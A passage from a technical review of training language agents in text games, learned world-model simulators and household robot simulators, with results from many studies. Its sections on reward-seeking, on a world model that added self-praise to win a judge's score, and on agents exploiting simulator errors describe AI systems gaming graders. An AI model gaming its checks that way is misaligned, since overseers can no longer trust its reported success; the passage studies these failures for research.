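Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that output only a command, without reasoning first. Of the 17 success rates they compare outside the training environment, 13 were lower without reasoning. The largest differences were on WebShop after ALFWorld training, where success fell from 15.2% to 0.8% with the WebShop start and from 30.5% to 1.0% with the warmed-up start.

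Leaving out reasoning had inconsistent effects on success in the training environment. From the WebShop start, it raised ALFWorld success from 73.0% to 77.0% but lowered Sokoban success from 48.5% to 35.5%. From the warmed-up start, it raised Sokoban success from 49.8% to 74.8%. A developer who looked only at that last result would turn reasoning off and miss that the same agent's ALFWorld success was 9.2%, compared with 20.0% when reasoning was kept.

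Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning makes an agent less likely to learn shallow rules that work in only one environment. But the starting success rates are for agents that reason, and the same models might have done worse in WebShop without reasoning even before the extra training, which could explain part of the difference. Testing the starting policies with and without reasoning would separate the immediate effect of reasoning from its effect on what the agent learns or forgets. Template collapse is another reason for caution, since an agent can write reasoning unrelated to its task at every step.

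### What warm-up protects

Liu and colleagues warmed up the model with supervised training on expert ScienceWorld episodes and the model's own ALFWorld and WebShop episodes, in a ratio of 19 to 3 to 1. They did not filter out the model's failed episodes. The mixture contained no Sokoban episodes, so the Sokoban results show what happens to a skill that warm-up does not cover.

| Test environment | Later training | Change from WebShop start | Change from warmed-up start |
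|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, in the mixture | WebShop | −15.0 | −4.9 |
| ALFWorld, in the mixture | Sokoban | −5.3 | −1.9 |
| WebShop, in the mixture | ALFWorld | −19.2 | −7.8 |
| WebShop, in the mixture | Sokoban | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| Sokoban, not in the mixture | ALFWorld | +1.5 | −4.3 |
| Sokoban, not in the mixture | WebShop | +0.3 | −5.1 |

Warm-up reduced the average loss in the environments it covered from 14.7 points to 4.7, but in Sokoban it turned a small gain into a loss. That loss appeared only after further training in another environment. A test right after warm-up would not have shown it, because Sokoban success was then 14.1%, slightly higher than the 12.5% of the WebShop start.

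These results support including in the warm-up every environment the agent is likely to need, even if the only available episodes are the model's own. They are weaker evidence that a broad mixture protects performance in unknown environments, because Liu and colleagues tried only one mixture and Sokoban was the only environment outside it. A better test would vary the number of environments in the warm-up, keep the total amount of data fixed, and hold out several environments for testing.

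### Varied training and reward-seeking

Training on more environments could also have the unwanted effect of encouraging reward-seeking, in which an agent works out what the success check accepts and aims for that. More environments may favour strategies that work in all of them, and reward-seeking is one, along with reading observations carefully and checking whether a command worked. A reward-seeking agent behaves like one that wants to do the task unless it finds a way to pass the check without doing the task.

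The hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely comes from *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor, so the threshold for taking over is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Real training is far more complex than the model, so real agents may not follow this pattern.

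Training in a variety of environments could favor a general strategy even if the total amount of training stays the same. As a simplified example, suppose training reinforces 10,000 successful episodes. In a single environment, a local habit such as searching cabinets before drawers could receive credit in all 10,000. If the episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can receive credit at most 100 times. A strategy that works everywhere can still receive credit in all 10,000, so it has a better chance of becoming dominant even if it was rare at first.

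Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about these pressures have been mostly qualitative, and measurements would give researchers a common way to test them.

Experiments on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking have given mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of o3 that their grader would reward one thing and that users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often chose what the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, and neither experiment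 tests the hypothesis about variety because neither varied the number of training environments.

Text-game simulators use little enough compute to make a direct test practical. Researchers could train copies of one model on one, five or 20 environments, with the same total number of episodes for each copy, then test them in a new game with a planted flaw like those of Roth and colleagues. They would need to measure how often each copy succeeds without using the flaw as well as how often it uses it, because a copy too weak to find the flaw would otherwise look trustworthy.

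## Training in a learned simulator

An agent can also train without its environment, in a world model that predicts the text the environment would print. ALFWorld hardly needs replacing, because its engine is fast, free and easy to reset. Researchers use it to test world models because they can compare each prediction with the real game. The technique is meant for environments where pages load slowly, sites limit requests or an action such as a purchase can't be undone, and for software with no public version to train in. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), a language model predicts how well a research agent's solution would score, because running the solution is expensive. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a Qwen Team report on simulating terminals, websites and other software, plays down cost and emphasises control, since a world model can produce rare conditions on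 request, such as a tool that fails halfway through a job.

At each step the agent sends a command $a_t$, and the world model $W$ predicts the reply:

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_{t+1}) = W(c, o_0, a_0, \hat{o}_1, a_1, \dots, \hat{o}_t, a_t).$$

The hats mark predictions. After the first step, the world model reads its own earlier predictions as if they had really happened. The background $c$ is information that the agent doesn't see. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to list the contents of every closed cabinet and drawer in an ALFWorld room, which the model would otherwise have to invent. The prediction $\hat{r}_{t+1}$ is optional and states whether the agent has completed the task. (WM-PPO is different, since Gao and colleagues used their world model only to value actions and still trained in the real environment.)

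### What decides success

A world model has no list of facts for a success check to read, so the reward has to come from somewhere else.

| Source of the reward | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the agent's commands in the real environment | A real environment with the same starting state | Uses real steps and can blame the agent for the world model's errors |
| A program that looks for required events in the episode | Written rules for each type of task | Accepts events that the world model predicted wrongly |
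| The world model's own prediction of success | Nothing extra | The same misunderstanding can corrupt both the observation and the reward |
| A separate language-model judge | A description of the expected result | Sees only predicted text and may respond to its wording |

Replaying the agent's actions in the real environment gives the most trustworthy outcome, but not always a fair one. Suppose the world model wrongly places a mug in cabinet 3, and the agent goes there and takes it. In the replay, the real game prints "Nothing happens." and the episode fails, so training discourages a choice that was right given what the agent read. Replaying also saves little if the real environment's steps use most of the resources, although it can be limited to a sample of episodes.

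### How well language models imitate text environments

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play 40,000 episodes each of ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld, and 70,000 of WebShop. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on both successful and failed episodes to predict the environment's responses. Given the true history, its prediction of the next response exactly matched the real one 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld, 98.6% in ScienceWorld, 79.1% in WebShop and 70.6% in TextWorld, where different wordings can describe the same state. The best model without such training on ALFWorld was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 77.0% with three examples in its prompt.

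Li and colleagues then tested whole episodes by having seven agents, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, play in both the real environments and the world model. They also replayed the commands from the world-model episodes in the real environments. The table gives average success rates.

| Environment | Played in the real environment | Played in the world model | World-model commands replayed in the real environment |
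|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| ALFWorld, new layouts of familiar rooms | 53.6% | 48.7% | 50.6% |
| ALFWorld, unseen rooms | 56.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

The ALFWorld results are close even in unseen rooms, partly because the world model was given each room's contents in advance and only had to apply familiar rules to them.

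Li and colleagues summarise each agent's results by dividing its replay success rate by its real success rate, but this ratio can hide false successes. GPT-4-turbo has a near-perfect ratio of 0.99 in ScienceWorld, yet it succeeded in 50.0% of episodes in the world model and only 36.6% when replayed, so more than a quarter of its apparent successes were false. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every TextWorld episode in the world model, but only 69% succeeded when replayed.

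In WebShop, the main difficulty was predicting search results. Starting GPT-4o's episodes with real search results raised its ratio from 0.56 to almost 1.

The world model was also less reliable with weak agents, whose odd commands rarely appear in GPT-4o's episodes. This is a concern for reinforcement learning because the policy usually starts weak and keeps changing. In a smaller ScienceWorld experiment, Li and colleagues replaced 4,000 GPT-4o episodes with 1,000 from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, although it was not one of the four.

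### How errors compound

If each prediction is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $T$ predictions in a row are right is $p^T$. At the 99.87% accuracy for ALFWorld, about 96% of 30-step episodes would contain no errors. At the 98.6% accuracy for ScienceWorld, about 66% of 30-step episodes would be error-free. At the 79% accuracy for WebShop, fewer than 10% of even ten-step episodes would be.

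The calculation is too pessimistic about the effect of errors, many of which don't matter. For example, a wrongly described picture on the wall won't affect an experiment on melting ice. But the calculation also uses accuracy figures that assume a correct history, which makes it too optimistic about later steps, because one error by the world model may lead to others.

Deshpande, whose study of world models supplied the partial-credit rules discussed earlier, gives examples of how this happens. In one ScienceWorld episode, the world model let the agent pick up the same thermometer three times in 17 turns. In another environment, the world model predicted a timeout for every attempt after a single failed call. Deshpande also checked automatically whether predictions agreed with the recorded state. One world model passed 96.8% of these checks in the first five turns and 91.7% after turn 25.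 For another, the pass rate fell from 96.1% to 89.4%.

### Masked diffusion models as simulators

Deshpande's main comparison was between two world models, Qwen3.5-27B and SDAR-8B. Qwen3.5-27B writes from left to right, like most language models. SDAR-8B is a masked diffusion model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, so a detail near the end of a reply can influence one near the beginning. Deshpande trained both models, with 27 billion and eight billion parameters respectively, on the same 239,403 examples from nine environments. None of the examples came from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld or AppWorld, the three environments used to test the agents.

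Deshpande first trained three small agents to imitate successful expert episodes from the real environments, about 1,000 in ALFWorld and 37 in ScienceWorld. Deshpande then trained them with GRPO in one of the world models and tested them in the real environments. With the diffusion model, the 1.2-billion-parameter agent LFM2.5 rose from 5.7% to 53.6% on ALFWorld. Mistral-7B rose from 1.7% to 34.3% on ALFWorld and from 3.3% to 48.4% on ScienceWorld.

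These gains include the effect of imitating experts, but GRPO in the diffusion model beat imitation alone in all nine combinations of agent and environment. It also beat GRPO in the ordinary world model in all nine, by an average of 5.3 points. These are the best results from a search over training settings, but training in the diffusion model also gave better results in 31 of 33 comparisons with matched settings. The study doesn't compare either method with GRPO in the real environments, so it is unclear how much performance the agents lost by training on predictions.

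For ScienceWorld, a program computed the reward by replaying each episode in a fresh copy of the real simulator and adjusting the score with the clamping rule described earlier. For ALFWorld, a program checked each episode for the required events without consulting the real game. Every ScienceWorld reward was therefore based on a true outcome, but an ALFWorld reward could be wrong if the world model had made a mistake.

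The world models were also given a lot of information about the games. Their ALFWorld prompt listed the conditions for each command. For example, the agent can take an object only from an open container at its location. Ordinary code tracked the agent's location, its inventory and the contents of the furniture. For ScienceWorld, a program first visited all ten rooms of the real simulator and recorded their contents. Anyone who can supply all this for a game could probably write much of a conventional simulator for it.

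Deshpande offers two explanations for the diffusion model's advantage. In 3.9% of turns, the diffusion model referred to objects or records that didn't exist, compared with 8.7% for the ordinary model. A smaller share of its GRPO groups also had identical rewards (34.6% against 47.3%), so more groups contributed to training. But some of the extra variation in reward could be noise, like the random slips in FrozenLake, because a world model that samples its replies can give two identical attempts different outcomes.

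### Training the simulator with a judge

The Qwen Team trained its world model partly by reinforcement learning, with a language-model judge scoring each predicted reply. The world model learned to add self-praise, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the prediction more accurate. In this case the simulator exploited the judge, but an agent acting in a simulator could learn to do the same if it writes text for a judge.

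The team used three remedies. It based part of the reward on code that checks whether a prediction is correct. It told the judge which content, such as the text of a file, had to match the real reply exactly, so adding praise to that content earned no reward. It also hid the world model's reasoning from the judge.

Other rewards failed for different reasons. Training barely progressed when the reward was based on the judge's verdict on whether a reply could have come from a real environment. When the judge had to choose between a prediction and a nearly identical real reply, its choice was arbitrary. Training also collapsed quickly when the team used many turns from the same episode as separate examples, because those turns shared long stretches of text. Using one turn per episode fixed this.

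Agents trained in the finished simulator were often rewarded according to rubrics written for each task. The team generated 4,000 simulated tasks for OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle email, files and similar work. Training on these tasks raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one real benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so the quality of the simulator mattered.

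Realistic replies from the simulator were not always enough to improve the agent. On Tool Decathlon, a test of multi-step work with software tools, ordinary training in the simulator lowered the score from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the simulator received more background information, along with instructions to introduce problems such as errors and incomplete results.

For web search, the team invented fictional worlds so that the agent could not answer from memory or mistake invented facts for real ones. The simulator's search results gave only partial information, so the agent had to open pages. Within the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in the simulator reached 50.3% on a real search benchmark, compared with 45.6% for one trained on a live search engine. The difference may come from the partial search results rather than from simulation itself, since a program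 could also shorten real results.

### Exploiting a wrong prediction

If the reward comes from predictions, training maximises the predicted return, not the real one. Suppose a world model wrongly predicts that an agent can clean a bowl at a countertop with no sink. With discounting, a policy that skips the trip to the sink gets a higher return in the world model than one that makes the trip, but it always fails in the real game.

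*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses this kind of reversal as a definition. A world model $W$ of a real environment $E$ is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_E(\pi) > J_E(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_W(\pi') > J_W(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The paper proves that if the set of possible policies is large enough, such a pair exists for essentially every world model that doesn't rank the policies exactly as the real environment does. A weaker form of exploitation is avoidable over a limited horizon. The proof doesn't show that training will find the worse policy, which depends on where it starts and how it explores.

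In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in the public WebShop world model from *From Word to World*, using the world model's own prediction of success as the reward. After 120 updates, the agent completed 51.5% of real test tasks, compared with 65.0% for an agent trained in the real WebShop. False successes rose from 37 per 1,024 attempts at update 30 to 131 at update 75, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. The rise in false successes would be expected if training were reinforcing the world model's errors, though some of it may reflect more completed purchases.

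A single false success also distorts the advantages of the other attempts in its GRPO group. In the earlier example of two successes in eight attempts, each success had an advantage of +1.73. If the world model also marks one failure as a success, all three get +1.29, so training reinforces the failed attempt as strongly as the real successes. The remaining five get −0.77.

To isolate the effect of the rewards, Mao and colleagues continued training from one checkpoint with either real or predicted rewards. Both agents still read simulated pages. After 30 more updates, the agent with real rewards reached 60.0% and the other reached 51.0%. Each result comes from a single run, but the difference suggests that real rewards can help even when the observations remain imperfect.

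An agent can also overfit to a simulated user. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a language model played the user during training. When the model's replies varied little, the agent's training reward rose faster and higher, but its real ability got worse. More varied replies reduced the problem.

### Replaying a sample of episodes

To measure false successes, one can take a random sample of the episodes that the world model marked as successful and replay their commands in the real environment from the same starting states. If 85 of 100 succeed, the share of real successes is probably between 77% and 91%. Repeating this every few updates shows whether false successes are becoming more common. The replay also shows the first reply that the world model predicted wrongly. If many false successes begin with the same wrong prediction, the agent has probably learned to exploit it.

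The sample should also include some failures. In the ALFWorld episodes that Mao and colleagues replayed, false failures outnumbered false successes by 97 to 45, whereas false successes were more common in WebShop.

Replays can correct the reward as well as measure its errors. With GRPO, it makes sense to replay whole groups, and some groups are more useful than others. If the world model marks all eight attempts as successes and all eight really failed, correcting them changes nothing, because every advantage is 0 either way. Groups with mixed outcomes usually matter more. Mao and colleagues trained a small text classifier to estimate how much a replay would change each group's advantages. Replaying the four highest-ranked groups out of 16 at each update led to 61.0% success on the real test tasks, compared with 53.5% for four random groups. But training the classifier took 13,248 replayed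 episodes. Choosing the groups with the most varied predicted rewards reached 56.5% without any of those episodes.

If it is practical to use the real environment for part of the training, mixing it with the world model may work better still. Mao and colleagues trained an agent for 30 updates in the real WebShop, then ran a random half of the groups there and the other half in the world model. The agent's final success rate was 68.5%, against 63.5% for training entirely in the real environment, and it used 40% fewer real groups. But its success rate had been only 52.5% at the previous test, 30 updates earlier, so this single run is weak evidence that mixing beats real training.

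A replay can fail because of the world model's errors rather than the agent's, so the policy also needs to play some episodes live in the real environment. A fictional world has no real counterpart to replay against, so live tests on real tasks are the only check.

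## Comparing simulator success with performance in the real world

When researchers replay an agent's commands to check a world model, the "real" environment is usually another simulator. A household robot also has to recognise a bowl, reach a cabinet without hitting anything, lift the bowl without dropping it, and understand requests however its owner words them. A success rate in a text game is weak evidence that it can do any of this. To estimate real performance, it helps to measure how much the success rate falls at each stage between the text game and the real task.

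### From text to 3D in ALFWorld

Shridhar and colleagues measured some of these losses by training their agent, BUTLER, in ALFWorld's text version and testing it in the 3D rooms without further training. The table gives success rates on unseen tasks, in percent. The first results column is for an agent trained on all six task types, and the others are for agents trained on a single type.

| Test | All tasks | Heat & Place | Cool & Place | Clean & Place |
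|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 35 | 83 | 91 | 74 |
| 3D, perfect perception and movement | 26 | 60 | 27 | 41 |
| 3D, object detector and route planner | 10 | 16 | 19 | 22 |
| 3D, detector and planner, goals worded by people | 3 | 5 | 17 | 22 |

With perfect perception and movement, the agent received a correct list of the objects in view and moved instantly to any piece of furniture it named. The fall from 35% to 26% therefore comes mostly from physical constraints that the text game lacks. For example, a large pot always fits in the microwave in the text game but may not in 3D. Some of the drop may also come from how Shridhar and colleagues picked the agents. They trained each one with eight random seeds and kept the version that scored best on these text games, and some of the luck in that score would not carry over to 3D.

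A real detector sometimes misses or misnames objects, and an agent that has to navigate can get stuck against furniture. These problems cut success from 26% to 10%. Replacing the template instructions with people's own descriptions lowered it by another seven percentage points.

The agent kept about 74% of its successes at the first stage, 38% at the second and 30% at the third. These shares don't reliably predict results for other agents, or even for other tasks. Success on cooling tasks fell most when physical constraints were added (91% to 27%), while success on heating tasks fell most when the agent had to see and travel for itself (60% to 16%).

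Even the 10% depended on help that a robot in an unfamiliar home would not have. The agent started with a map of the room that gave the position of every piece of furniture and the best place to stand to use it. To pick something up, the agent named the action and outlined the object in the image, and the simulator carried out the action. The agent also received a signal from the simulator showing whether each command had worked.

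Leaving physical detail out of training helped an agent in rooms it had not seen. Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent in text and another in 3D for 50,000 episodes each, then tested both in 3D with perfect perception and movement. In unseen rooms, the text-trained agent succeeded 34.3% of the time and the 3D-trained agent 23.1%. In familiar rooms, the text-trained agent did worse, at 27.1% against 33.6%.

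### Acting from images in household simulators

Agents can now do much better from images. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks and on 200 tasks in VirtualHome, another household simulator. The agents were given only camera images, with no list of admissible actions.

| Agent | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
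| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing each action from the image | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, choosing each action from the image | 91.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B with a symbolic planner | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with a symbolic planner | 99.5% | 97.8% |

In the planner versions, a vision-language model first explores the room and records the facts that the goal depends on, such as which container holds the apple. The language model then uses this record to propose commands. Logical rules block any command that is impossible in the current state, and a search compares the remaining plans. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the rules alone gave 32.3% on ALFWorld and the search alone 29.2%, but the two together gave 95.5%. Most of the remaining failures came from perception. For example, the vision-language model did not record a fork that blended into the tabletop.

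The planner needs information that would not be available in a real home. Albinhassan and colleagues took each goal from the benchmark's logical annotation instead of a sentence, and wrote out the conditions and effects of every command. The simulator also sent a short error message when an action failed, and it treated heating an egg as a single command.

Bang, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, used smaller actions and included instructions in people's own words. Their agent had to draw a box around each object it used. It completed 86.5% of 429 tasks based on ALFWorld's unseen set, though it followed an expert's route between objects and received the subgoals in advance. Of the skills tested, predicting and explaining the effects of actions mattered most, and success fell by 9.3 points without training in it. Chen and Chen's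 text agents lacked a similar skill, as they rarely detected that a command had failed.

A benchmark with images does not always test vision. In *EmbodiedBench* (2025), GPT-4o completed 65.1% of tasks in an ALFRED-based environment with images and 65.6% with text only. These early-2025 scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the comparison still shows a weakness in the test. According to *RoboAgent* (2026), this environment has a `find` command that takes the agent to any object, and its test rooms also appear in ALFRED's training tasks. ALFWorld agents can only go to furniture and have to search it, so success rates in the two environments are not interchangeable.

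### Household tasks with a simulated robot body

The annual BEHAVIOR Challenge comes closer to robotics. A simulated two-armed robot has to drive through a house and complete whole chores, using only its cameras, depth sensors and the positions of its own joints. The 2026 challenge had 100 tasks in seven scenes, with 20,000 demonstrations by people controlling the robot remotely. The *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks systems by Q-score, the share of a task's subgoals that are met at the end. If a goal can be met in several ways, the score uses the one the robot came closest to completing.

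He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, whose own system came second in 2026, give the official results on episodes that the teams had not seen:

| System | Tasks | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2026 winner | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026 second place | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |

The two years differ in tasks and time limits, but the improvement is real. On the 50 tasks from 2025, in the public test episodes, the system of He and colleagues reached 38.1% full success, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner, despite a shorter time limit of 1.5 times the average human time instead of twice.

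The best system still leaves more than half of the chores unfinished, despite its Q-score of 0.683.

A general-purpose model can also control the robot. He and colleagues describe an agent built on GPT-6 Astra that completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Including preparation, it used over 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task, while people took about six minutes on average. The simulator limits the number of steps but not the time the model takes between them, whereas a pan in a real kitchen would keep heating during that time.

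The challenge also has less variety than a home. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the 2025 winner, reports that the test episodes used new positions for the objects and the robot, drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrations. The 2026 runner-up received a number identifying the task and had separate sets of weights for 17 groups of tasks, but it had no number or weights for any task outside the challenge's 100.

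Scores on public test episodes also need careful interpretation. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from the AutoLab group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics, reports 45.4% full success for A²-MEAS on the public episodes, but the system scored 32.0% on the official private test. The developers may have improved it between the two tests, or chosen settings that suited the public episodes. Public scores are not always inflated, since He and colleagues got almost the same result on both sets. But when they took the best past result for each public episode, their score rose from 40.9% to 79.5%.

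### What a text command hides

To carry out ALFWorld's `heat` command on an egg, a robot has to open the microwave, put the egg inside, close the door, start it, wait, and take the egg out. If the robot gets each of these six steps right 95% of the time, it completes all six in 74% of attempts. It would complete a chore with five such commands only 21% of the time. Retrying raises these figures, unless the first failure did something irreversible, such as breaking the egg.

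A text agent's mistake usually wastes one command, and the environment resets before the next episode, but a mistake in the real world can cause permanent damage. *OopsieVerse* (2026) models such damage in household simulators. Its tasks include pouring water near electronics, forcing a drawer and handling objects near a flame, and a robot can complete them while still ruining something.

*SafeCasa* (2026) collects robot episodes that count as successes even though the robot let go too early and the object happened to land in the right place, or the robot hit something else on the way. A success check can account for some of these faults. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) defines a stricter measure, the Q-score, which deducts credit if a mug or kettle ends up tilted by more than 30° or the robot drops it.

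A success rate can leave out much of what goes wrong in a cluttered scene. In *RoboPRO* (2026), adding objects to the scene lowered the success rates of three robot policies by 9 to 13 percentage points. The rate of collisions with objects rose much more, from 3% to between 27% and 37%.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides safety rules for 200 simulated tasks and a program that checks them at every step. It tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Among the models trained on the tasks, 6% to 21% of successful episodes broke a safety rule. Two of these models succeeded almost equally often (32.0% and 31.8%), but one broke a rule in 23.8% of episodes and the other in 17.5%. Models without this training looked safe in about 80% of episodes, largely because they often touched nothing. The share of episodes that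 are both successful and safe is therefore worth reporting.

### Running the same policy in simulation and on hardware

The most direct way to test a simulator is to run several policies both in it and on a real robot. Let $S_i$ be the simulated success rate of policy $i$ and $R_i$ its real one. Suppose three policies have these rates:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
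| B | 55% | 45% |
| C | 20% | 10% |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points $(S_i, R_i)$ follow a straight line, and here it is 0.97. It can be this high even if every simulated rate is wrong, as long as the errors are similar. Spearman correlation uses only the rankings, and it is 0.5 because the simulator puts A and B in the wrong order.

Spearman correlation treats all ranking mistakes alike, although confusing A with B costs little and confusing A with C would cost a lot. Researchers therefore also use the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, one finds, for each policy, the ranking mistake with the largest difference in real success, and then averages these differences:

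$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j\big].$$

In the example, A and B each contribute 5 points and C contributes 0, so the MMRV is 3.3 points. None of these measures captures the simulator's tendency to score too low. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, measures this with the mean bias error, the average of $S_i - R_i$, which is −13 points in the example.

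*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot arm, using five policies and nine tabletop tasks. The tests changed the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects. These are averages over the kinds of change that each simulator supports:

| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
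| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 12.8 points |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 6.0 points |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 3.0 points |
| REALM, after training the policies briefly in it | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.5 points |

The averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real-world ranking exactly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it under visual changes. REALM was the only simulator that matched the real robot on which kinds of change reduced performance most (new objects) and least (visual changes).

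The brief training used about ten demonstrations per task and was meant to familiarise the policies with the simulator's graphics and physics. It lowered some success rates. With 20 demonstrations, the policies' weaknesses in the simulator resembled their real-world weaknesses less than they did without this training, perhaps because the policies had started to memorise the tasks.

These correlations are uncertain. With five policies, swapping two adjacent policies in a perfect ranking lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.9. Each real-world success rate under one kind of change comes from about 45 attempts and could be off by 15 percentage points in either direction, so some of the real-world rankings may be wrong.

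Peng and colleagues ran three policies in simulation and on a real arm, with 30 attempts in each of 12 matched combinations of policy, task and condition. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates and 0.88 for rates of safe success. The simulator also ranked the policies correctly by safe success in all four settings. For the rate of safety violations, however, the correlation was only 0.09. The same kinds of accident happened in both, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer, but a policy's simulated accident rate did not predict its real one. Small samples may explain part of this, since a 20% rate from 30 attempts has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Also, people judged the real episodes, while a program judged the simulated ones.

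A simulator can be accurate enough to choose a policy but not to predict how often that policy will succeed. Being accurate enough for either purpose does not make it a reliable measure of harm.

### Simulators rebuilt from real scenes

A simulator might match reality better if researchers base it on the room where the robot will work. They photograph or film the room, reconstruct its shapes and surfaces, estimate properties such as weight and friction, and add a model of the robot. They can then move the objects or change the lighting to create many versions of one task.

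*DREAM* (2026) tested three types of policy on two tasks, both in such a reconstruction and on the real robot, with matching object positions and the same definition of success. The comparison between policies came out the same in both settings, but success rates in the reconstruction were 7 to 14 points lower than on the real robot in every case except one, where they agreed. Adding ten points to every simulated score would make most of them more accurate but make the exception less accurate.

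In *WorldComposer* (2026), which uses generated variations of real scenes, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.91 across three tasks and were close to equal. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted success for six policies differed from real success by an average of 2.41 points over 90 matched sessions. Success rates can therefore be predicted accurately in a setting that researchers have modelled closely, but the same model may not be as accurate for a new task or a very different policy.

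Which part of the reconstruction matters most depends on the task. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) builds scenes from many small coloured blobs fitted to photographs and adds a physical model for soft objects such as rope. For pushing a block, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success fell to 0.53 without colour matching but was still 0.91 without the adjustments to the physics. For packing a soft toy, the physics mattered more, as the correlation was 0.69 without those adjustments and 0.81 without colour matching. In one case, simulated and real success both peaked after 5,000 training updates and had fallen sharply by 7,000, so the simulator would have helped to choose which version of the policy to keep.

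Some reconstructions have had little testing against the real world. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) turns videos of robots into simulated scenes but compares policies with the real world on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. This is encouraging, but the policies differed so much in performance that even a rough simulator might have told them apart.

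Reconstructions can also supply training data. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes policies that learned entirely in rebuilt scenes and then worked for hours on physical robots. It also reports that the simulations predicted which policies would do better and where they would fail. These predictions concern relative performance, as in DREAM.

### Training on success in the real world

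Using real-world success as the reward would remove the simulator's errors, but each episode would take longer. Embodied Planner-R1 runs 640 episodes per training step, which take under two minutes at the speed of ALFWorld's text environment. If each episode were a six-minute household chore, they would take 64 hours of robot time, not counting the time needed to put the objects back.

GRPO is an especially poor fit for real-world training because every attempt in a group should start from the same state. A person can return a mug to a mark on the table but can't exactly restore a spilled drink or a half-cleaned pan. Filtered imitation and PPO don't need identical starts. The runner-up in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge trained repeatedly on its own successes, though in simulation.

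The reward also becomes less certain, because determining whether the robot succeeded takes a person, extra sensors or a fallible vision-language model. If someone had to stop the robot, the episode should count as a failure even if the table looks right afterwards. Peng and colleagues argue that robots can't learn safety mainly from real failures, since the damage is costly and hard to undo.

A more practical plan is to learn most of the task from demonstrations or simulation and use real attempts for the steps that still fail. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot making pour-over coffee. At two steps with the paper filter, the policy recovered from a failure in only 14 and 8 of 100 attempts. Adding a small network that used the history of the failed attempt raised these to 94 and 82. In the method's full version, this network learns from corrective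 instructions and expert continuations, not from a success reward, so the result is stronger evidence for training on recovery than for using real-world reward.

The same policy, without corrections during the task, succeeded in 57.9% of attempts on 12 real tabletop tasks and in 94.0% on a simulated test of two-handed manipulation. The tasks differ, so the 36-point difference does not measure the gap between simulation and reality. Measuring that gap would require matched tasks, as in the work of Peng and colleagues.

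### Calendar tasks and other digital work

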